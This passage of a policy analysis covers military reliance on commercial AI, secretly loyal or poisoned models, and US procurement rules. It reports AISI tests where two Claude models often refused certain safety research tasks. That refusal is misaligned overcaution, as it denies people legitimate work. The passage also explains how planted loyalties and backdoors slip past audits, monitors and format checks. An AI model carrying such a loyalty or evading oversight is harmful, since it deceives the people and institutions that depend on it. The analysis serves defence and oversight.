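50 × 100 × 20 = 100,000 conversations.

Lamerton and Roger call even a moderately broad search of this kind prohibitive, which seems too pessimistic for a defence ministry. If each automated conversation cost $1, the whole search would cost $100,000, which is little compared with a contract worth up to $200 million. Comparison runs on untrained models would add to the bill, but they are essential because those models sometimes look loyal too. When an automated auditor knew exactly what to look for, the smallest untrained Qwen produced loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations. The bigger weakness is that the list may not include the right name.

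Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* is more optimistic about the present, and says that audits without access to the weights could probably catch a secret loyalty today. This is more plausible for a broad loyalty, which today's models would probably pursue clumsily and in many conversations, than for the narrow one that Lamerton and Roger built. Forethought also says that models may get better at keeping secrets. AISI has already found that models can reliably tell alignment tests from ordinary use when prompted to do so. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests failed to distinguish normal models from "Hacker-Opus", which researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave.

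### Reasons to doubt the threat

Large companies are bad at keeping secrets. Suppose 20 employees would have to know about a planted loyalty, and each had a 5% chance of speaking out within a year. The chance that all of them stayed silent would be

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36,

and it would fall every year. With only two people involved it would be about 0.90, so a great deal depends on how many the work requires.

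One reply, implied by the coup argument, is that automation would reduce the number of witnesses inside AI companies just as it would reduce the number of soldiers. Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code Anthropic was merging in November 2026. They also report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, out of perhaps 50 to 100 million, and that people read about 50 of them.

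These numbers are startling, but they cover only safety reviews of what AI agents do. An engineer may still read the training data for other reasons, and senior staff still decide on releases and other steps that are hard to reverse. So for now the objection holds up fairly well for a plot by a company's leadership, which would probably need help from several teams, but it is weaker for one trusted engineer working alone.

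Planted behaviour of this complexity is also unreliable. If a coup required a model to act for the plotter on ten separate occasions, and it did so 70% of the time, all ten would succeed with a probability of

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03.

Lamerton and Roger's models did even worse in freer conversations with an automated auditor, where the loyalty appeared 40% to 50% of the time. They say that an attacker with more resources and better data could close the gap. In the discussion below the research agenda, one of its authors thought, though not with certainty, that people could give an AI agent a specific loyalty in the near term. A plotter may not need all ten successes if one well-timed failure of the defenders' systems is enough, but he would be risking his life on a model he could hardly rehearse with.

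A third doubt is that competition between suppliers could limit the danger. If half an army's systems ran on another company's model, the secretly loyal model could not control everything, and the other might expose it. But this protection requires an army to divide its work between suppliers, and according to Emil Michael, the Pentagon had only one model on its classified networks until 2026.

Finally, a would-be dictator may have easier options than a hidden loyalty. A president can appoint loyal generals, and the head of an AI company can use its best model before anyone else has it. Davidson and colleagues partly concede this by treating open loyalty and exclusive access as separate dangers. A hidden loyalty does have the advantage that nobody organises against it. When Hegseth wanted Claude without Anthropic's limits, he had to ask Anthropic, which publicly refused, and two lawsuits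 followed. Secrecy adds little for a leader who already controls the army and the courts, but it would be more useful to an outsider, such as a foreign intelligence service or an executive with no legal claim to power.

### Safeguards inside the developer

Most of the proposed safeguards resemble the controls that banks use against theft by their own staff. A developer could record the source of every change to a model's training, not only the source of its data, and who approved each change. Banerjee and Aarne want these logs to be tamper-proof. Forethought suggests that research may show defenders can win only if the company has recorded all of its training data. Companies would then need to start keeping records well before the danger arrives, because nobody can reconstruct them afterwards.

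Requiring approval from several people limits what one insider can do. If one engineer in 1,000 would abuse such access, the chance that two chosen at random would both do so is about one in a million. An executive who picks both engineers removes most of that protection, so the research agenda recommends that strict access rules cover executives too. Staff can also bypass a review, as xAI says someone did to change Grok's prompt in May 2025.

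Pistillo and colleagues propose testing whether reviewers are paying attention. The company would plant harmless flaws, such as a fake backdoor in some code, and count how many got past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. American airport security similarly projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Apollo has run such tests on automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but nobody has published one on human reviewers.

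Some outside testing already takes place. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models through the ordinary developer interface, with some safety filters relaxed. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes government tests in which four models worked as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. AISI found no sabotage, though two Claude models often refused certain safety research tasks. These tests are designed to find models that misbehave of their own accord, and would reveal a loyalty to a particular person only by luck.

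Anthropic also audits its new models before release and has cited those audits as evidence that Claude is unlikely to sabotage the company's work. But in its pilot report on that risk, Anthropic (2025) left out threats in which deliberate human wrongdoing plays a central role, a category that includes hidden loyalties.

Deeper outside audits are still mostly at the planning stage. Pistillo and colleagues write that in the most extensive independent assessment so far, most of the decisive evidence was redacted, and a planned check on how much computing power went to safety was dropped midway. Companies and governments have recently shown interest in evaluators who would work inside the developer, where they could read training data and records of changes that an auditor with only a chat window cannot see. Banerjee and Aarne judge that all the main defences, including secure infrastructure,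 data checks and monitoring in use, are significantly underdeveloped, and they doubt that market incentives will fix this. They want intelligence agencies to test developers' security, and they want private firms to try to poison leading models under government supervision.

The last safeguard is for the customer to use different suppliers for different forces. If an army used one company's model, a navy another's and the police a third's, a single compromised model could not direct them all. The United States has enough suppliers to do this, but GenAI.mil and Maven each offer one set of models to all the forces. Separate models would require some extra training and testing, but the forces could keep their shared map. The systems that monitor the models would have to come from different suppliers too. In one experiment the research agenda cites, 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a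 backdoor in a safety classifier.

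## Government purchasing rules meant to limit dependence

An agency can change suppliers or refuse an update only if its contract allows it and another system can read its data. Since April 2025 the US government has written several rules meant to secure these terms. They give buyers useful rights over their data and some warning of changes. But the main civilian rule does not apply to the military and intelligence systems where losing a supplier would probably do the most harm.

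### What American agencies can demand

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the director of the White House budget office, told agencies to avoid "significant and costly dependencies on a single vendor". It covers contracts that agencies put out to bid from the end of September 2025 and renewals of older ones. It exempts intelligence agencies and any AI that is part of a national security system, so it almost certainly does not cover Maven or the models on the Pentagon's classified networks.

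The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of the government, issued its own contract clause on 28 September 2026. The clause covers products bought through GSA in which a language model is an important part and handles government data. According to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, the clause took effect on 19 October, and formal rulemaking with public comment will follow. For now it is a "class deviation", a departure from GSA's own regulations that works as policy until the agency withdraws it or makes it permanent.

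| What the buyer wants | Budget office memo, 2025 | GSA clause, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| To move to another supplier | Contract terms on moving data and models, licences and prices | Export of government data in open or standard formats |
| To keep its data out of commercial training | Required, unless the agency consents | Required, unless the contract allows it |
| Warning of changes | Agencies should consider asking for notice of new features | 30 days' notice before the contractor adds or replaces a model |
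| To test the model | Tests on the agency's own data, which the supplier should not see | Automated government tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors |
| To stop using it | Agencies should set criteria in advance where practicable | The government may suspend use at any time |

The rule on training data protects secrets and also limits lock-in. A supplier that could train on an agency's records would get better at the agency's work than any rival could, and the agency would find it harder each year to switch suppliers.

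Vought also wants agencies to obtain rights to the code and models that a supplier produces under the contract. If the Pentagon had secured such rights from Palantir, it could have given another integrator the workflows that Maven's users built. His memo encourages but does not require agencies to make suppliers restore the previous version of a model when a new one performs badly.

The GSA clause gives agencies less control over updates than its 30-day notice suggests. A contractor has seven days to report a change that makes a model noticeably more biased, less safe or less accurate, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. A report assistant that read 3,000 reports a day could process 21,000 before the agency heard about the problem. When a provider retires a model, the contractor must tell the agency within five business days and do its best to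 supply the successor. A contractor using another company's model can report only what the provider tells it, but Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out that the contractor is responsible for meeting the clause even though it does not control the model.

The clause also requires the contractor, when the contract ends, to delete the government's data and anything it custom-built for the government, including fine-tuned weights, unless the contracting officer orders otherwise in writing. This protects secrets, but an agency that had a model adapted to its work and forgot to ask for a copy would have to pay for the adaptation again.

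### Neutral models and the defence acts

A separate set of rules concerns political bias. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the government not to buy models with "ideological biases or social agendas", and in December the budget office told suppliers to provide documents showing how they complied, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

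GSA's June draft would have banned suppliers from introducing partisan bias through training data, fine-tuning, system prompts or the documents a model retrieves. That list covers every method xAI used or proposed for changing Grok's politics. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that the final clause requires only "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective. The weaker rule is easier to apply fairly, since nobody has a clear test for "ideological dogmas". But it would do little to restrain an owner like Musk, who seems to believe he is correcting a bias when he changes Grok's answers.

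The clause may be more useful against foreign influence. Contractors have to find out and disclose whether anyone modified the model at a foreign government's request or to comply with a foreign government's rules. An agency offered a product built on DeepSeek would therefore learn about the Chinese rules behind it, but the clause would not reveal that an American model was trained on Chinese state news, because nobody modified that model on China's behalf.

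For the military, Congress has acted mainly through the annual defence authorisation act. Most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has passed this way, according to Kraus (2026) in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. The act for 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it bans certain foreign AI products such as DeepSeek, sets up a framework for assessing and overseeing AI models, and provides for physical and cybersecurity requirements in AI purchases. These provisions help the Pentagon exclude suppliers it distrusts and examine those it uses, but they help less when it depends on a supplier it trusts.

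In July 2026, Congress was still considering separate House and Senate versions of the act for 2027. A text from the House Armed Services Committee includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities in the Pentagon and a framework for deploying models quickly. Faster approval would shorten the wait for a replacement, which is the most expensive part of a withdrawal, but it could leave testers less time to notice if the replacement is worse.

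### Models as replaceable parts

Contract terms are of little use if the software stops working without one particular model. Wei and Shu therefore want armed forces to treat models as replaceable parts and to own the software around them. In their design, the hypothetical report assistant would work like this:

1. State-owned software takes in each report, records where it came from and rates how reliable the source is.
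2. One or more commercial models read the report and return a structured answer, such as a site, a rank and a reason. They cannot issue commands.
3. State-owned software converts every model's answer into the same format, checks it against the army's rules and decides whether it needs another model or a senior reviewer.
4. An authorised officer accepts or rejects the result.
5. A log records the model, its version, the prompt, the rules that applied and what the officer did.

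The common format in the third step does the most to make models replaceable. If the targeting software takes a site, a rank and a reason, engineers can connect a new model by translating its answers into those three fields, without changing later parts of the system. Wei and Shu also want a degraded mode for when no suitable model is available. For the report assistant, this could be a keyword search that officers already know how to use.

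One proposed test for buyers is whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. It is a good test because an army can run it by switching off the main model for a day and seeing what happens.

The design helps most when a supplier withdraws. If a second model is already connected and cleared for secret work, the state-owned software can start sending reports to it within minutes, and the army keeps its rules and logs. But keeping a second model ready takes a lot of work. Somebody has to adapt the prompts to it, check its answers and get security approval, and then repeat this for every new version. The Pentagon reportedly needed months to replace Claude in some of its systems.

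The design also only shifts dependence to another company if the state does not really own the software in the middle. Maven already lets users choose among models from several companies, as Wei and Shu propose, but Palantir owns it. If an army hired a contractor to build the state-owned layer and could not maintain it without that contractor, it could replace its model providers but would still depend on the contractor.

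To catch an unwanted update, the army can keep the old version of the model while it runs both versions on the same reports and compares their answers. This takes less work than ordinary testing because software can find disagreements without anyone having to work out the right answers. If the new model began to refuse reports about one country, for example, the refusals would show up in the first day's comparison.

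The army can keep using the old version only if it has a copy or a contract that requires the provider to keep running it. With a hosted model and no such contract, the army could tell from its log exactly when the answers changed, but the provider might already have deleted the old model. An army that kept a version too long would also miss corrections, as it would have with a frozen copy of Grok 4.

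Wei and Shu do not include model poisoning among the threats they consider, and their design helps least against it. If a hidden trigger makes the model rank a site low, the answer still has a site, a rank and a plausible reason, so it passes the format check. It also breaks none of the army's rules. An officer who sees the site at the bottom of a long list has no reason to question its rank. Recording where each report came from doesn't help either, because the fault came from the training data.

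A second model might expose the fault by ranking the site high, but two good models often disagree for harmless reasons. If they disagreed on 5% of reports and the trigger appeared in one report in 10,000, the reviewers would face about 500 ordinary disagreements for each one that the poison caused. They would probably stop checking carefully long before they reached that one.

The design helps once someone has discovered that a model is poisoned. The log shows which decisions relied on it, and the software can switch to another model. The design also prevents a poisoned model from acting directly, which matters more for agents that run commands than for an assistant that makes lists. The army would still need to inspect the weights or the training data to find the poisoning beforehand, but GSA's June draft expressly allowed contractors to withhold weights, source code and trade secrets.

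### How much several suppliers help

Wei and Shu's design assumes that the second model will be available when the first is not and right when the first is wrong. Both assumptions depend on what the suppliers share.

A second supplier is valuable when companies withdraw for their own reasons. If each of three suppliers has a 5% chance of leaving in a given year and they decide independently, the chance of losing all three is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. If there is also a 2% chance that the government of the country where all three are based orders them to stop, the chance of losing all three rises to just over 2%, and a fourth supplier from the same country would barely reduce it. The US government is unlikely to order its own suppliers to stop serving it, so it benefits most from having several. A foreign army that buys from three American companies is much more exposed, as the export controls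 on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed in June 2026.

Models from different companies may also run in the same data centre. Gupta notes that Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates in 2026. If an operator's main and backup models, rented from different companies, had both been running in one of those centres, a single drone could have stopped both. Competing models can also depend on the same suppliers. Many run on Nvidia's chips, and Anthropic and OpenAI both bought training data from Mercor.

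Errors are harder to assess. If two models each miss 10% of important sites and their errors are independent, both will miss 1% of the sites. But if the second model misses half of the sites that the first one misses, both will miss 5%, and the backup will prevent far fewer mistakes than the army expects. The army therefore needs to know how often the second model is wrong when the first one is.

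Studies of propaganda give a rough idea of whether different chatbots make the same errors. In NewsGuard's audit, six of ten chatbots accepted the same false story about Ukraine banning Truth Social. NewsGuard later reported about 16% wrong answers to questions without malicious instructions. At that rate, if ten chatbots erred independently, six or more would fail together on about one question in 500, and NewsGuard asked only 30 such questions. This suggests that the chatbots shared an error, but the evidence is weak. The 16% figure can be read another way, which would make such a cluster occur about once in 60 questions, and NewsGuard may have chosen the story because so many chatbots got it wrong.

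The evidence on Chinese state media supports the same conclusion more strongly, because all the newer commercial models in that research were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English. An analyst who asked several of them the same question in Chinese and got similar answers might take the agreement as confirmation, when the models had simply learned from the same censored text.

Some errors are limited to one or a few suppliers. In the smaller audit of the Pravda network, Copilot cited the network's sites far more often than Grok did, and ChatGPT and Gemini never cited them. Those citations came from each company's web search, so changing supplier would have removed most of them. Using several suppliers therefore seems to help more with faults in the software around a model than with faults in the text that all the models learned from. A buyer could check this for its own work by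 giving each model the same few thousand old reports with known outcomes and counting the mistakes the models share.

### States without a leading provider

For most states, all the leading providers are foreign. Gupta quotes an estimate by Carnegie Endowment researchers that the United States and China control 90% of the world's computing power and employ 70% of its top machine-learning researchers. Other states can buy from an ally, run open-weight models themselves or build their own, but each option leaves them dependent in a different way.

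| Choice | Example | What the state no longer depends on | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy from an ally | NATO's version of Maven | Its own ability to build a system | The supplier and the supplier's government |
| Run an open-weight model | Models adapted for Ukrainian | The provider's permission to keep using its copy | Foreign training choices, chips and future versions |
| Build a model on foreign chips | South Korea's national model project | A foreign company's rules and updates | Chips from Nvidia |
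| Expand national computing | India's IndiaAI Mission | Some rented foreign computing | Foreign chips and, for most work, American servers |

Buying an AI system is the quickest way to get a good one but gives the buyer the least control over it. Gupta compares this to India's purchase of French Rafale fighters. France kept the source code for the radar and mission computer, so India needs French permission to add its own weapons. Under the CLOUD Act, US authorities can also make American companies hand over data stored anywhere in the world, so storing data in Mumbai or Frankfurt doesn't protect it if an American company runs the data centre.

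An alliance may reduce the risk of a cut-off by making one more politically damaging. In February 2026 India joined Pax Silica, a US-led coalition that coordinates technology supply from minerals to advanced AI. Gupta calls this "managed dependency". It is probably better than dependence without an alliance, but Washington sets the coalition's terms, and the June export controls did not exempt friendly governments.

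A state's engineers can modify an open-weight model without asking anyone, an ability that France withheld from India. Developers have already adapted such models for Ukrainian and other languages. But the provider may stop publishing new versions, and copies keep the limits of the original training, as with DeepSeek.

South Korea has committed $75 billion to its own AI. Its national model project runs on Nvidia chips leased from Korean cloud companies, so no foreign provider can change the model or switch it off. In Europe, TildeOpen's developers chose which Russian-language pages to remove from the training data, whereas a ministry that buys an American model has to leave that decision to the supplier. But a national model can easily be worse than the one it replaces, and a ministry that used a weaker model to read intelligence would accept more errors in return for more control.

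India is further from independence in AI computing than South Korea. The IndiaAI Mission has installed more than 38,000 processors, all of them foreign, and Gupta writes that 90% of the country's AI computing runs on American servers. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) suggest measuring independence partly by the share of a nation's computing that comes from its own sources. Based on Gupta's figure, India would score at most 0.1 out of 1 on this measure. South Korea's project would score much higher, unless the measure counted Nvidia's chips as foreign.

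Some AI suppliers can cut off a customer much faster than others. The owner of a hosted model can do it in minutes, but a government that blocks chip exports stops only the next delivery, and the chips already in Seoul keep working for years. Gupta therefore goes too far in arguing that where the components come from "does not change the fundamental exposure". Politics did influence which countries got Nvidia's newest chips first in late 2025, and a state that waits too long for new chips will fall behind. But a state in that position has time to negotiate, find another source or use what it has more carefully. A state with limited money would therefore do well to secure a working copy of a model and the computers to run it before it tries to make chips.

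### Who checks the buyer

The American rules weaken suppliers, and critics object that the rules transfer the suppliers' power to the executive without giving anyone the means to check it. GSA's first draft, from March 2026, supports this objection. It would have given the government a licence to use AI systems "for any lawful Government purpose", the principle that Anthropic had just refused to accept from the Pentagon. It would also have prohibited suppliers from refusing a task because of their own policies, according to Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026). Kelsey Hayes, a lawyer who advises government contractors, called the draft's attempt to override commercial terms "jaw-dropping" in FedScoop's *GSA extends comments on sweeping AI clause after industry pushback*.

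If every supplier had to accept such terms, none could do what Microsoft did when it cut off part of Unit 8200's service. That was a poor check, since it came late and depended on a newspaper's reporting, but no court or legislature had done as much. Losing this check would matter most for uses that existing law does not clearly cover, such as having a model read every public post about millions of citizens.

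GSA dropped the broad licence in June after companies protested, and limited government use to the purposes in each contract. The final clause still overrides a supplier's commercial terms where they conflict with it. It also lets officials suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft let them do so only until the supplier had fixed the problem.

The government's power to stop using a product is not very alarming by itself, since any customer can do the same. But the government may also test a model for "other factors determined by the Government", and it could use the two powers together to pressure providers. A provider that sells one model to everyone might change the model's answers to please officials, and the public would then get those answers too.

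The best reply is that an elected government has a better claim than a company's executives to decide what the military may do with AI. Voters can remove a president, and judges can strike down an unlawful order, as a federal judge in California did in August 2026 with one of the two designations of Anthropic. Nobody elected Musk or Amodei, and a different chief executive could drop Anthropic's limits. Companies are also less of a check than the objection assumes, because Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov.

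This reply is strong on who should write the rules but weaker on whether anyone will find out when officials break them. Voters cannot punish officials for a classified use they have never heard of. Courts often defer to the government on national security, as the D.C. Circuit did. And GSA wrote its clause as agency policy, so Congress never voted on it.

Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees efforts in both the House and Senate versions of the 2027 defence act to check the Pentagon's power over policy. A programme for reporting AI incidents could help if its reports went to Congress as well as the Pentagon. Gupta would go further and require parliamentary approval before a government reuses citizens' welfare data for security work. She cites a Kenyan court case over Huduma Namba, the national digital identity scheme, as a precedent.

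GSA's clause requires some of the records that such oversight would need. When a model works in several steps, the supplier must give the government a summary of the steps and an audit trail. These records now go to the agency that uses the model, which may have reason to hide what they show. Congress could require agencies to give the same records to their inspectors general, and extend the requirement to the classified systems that the budget office's memo leaves out.
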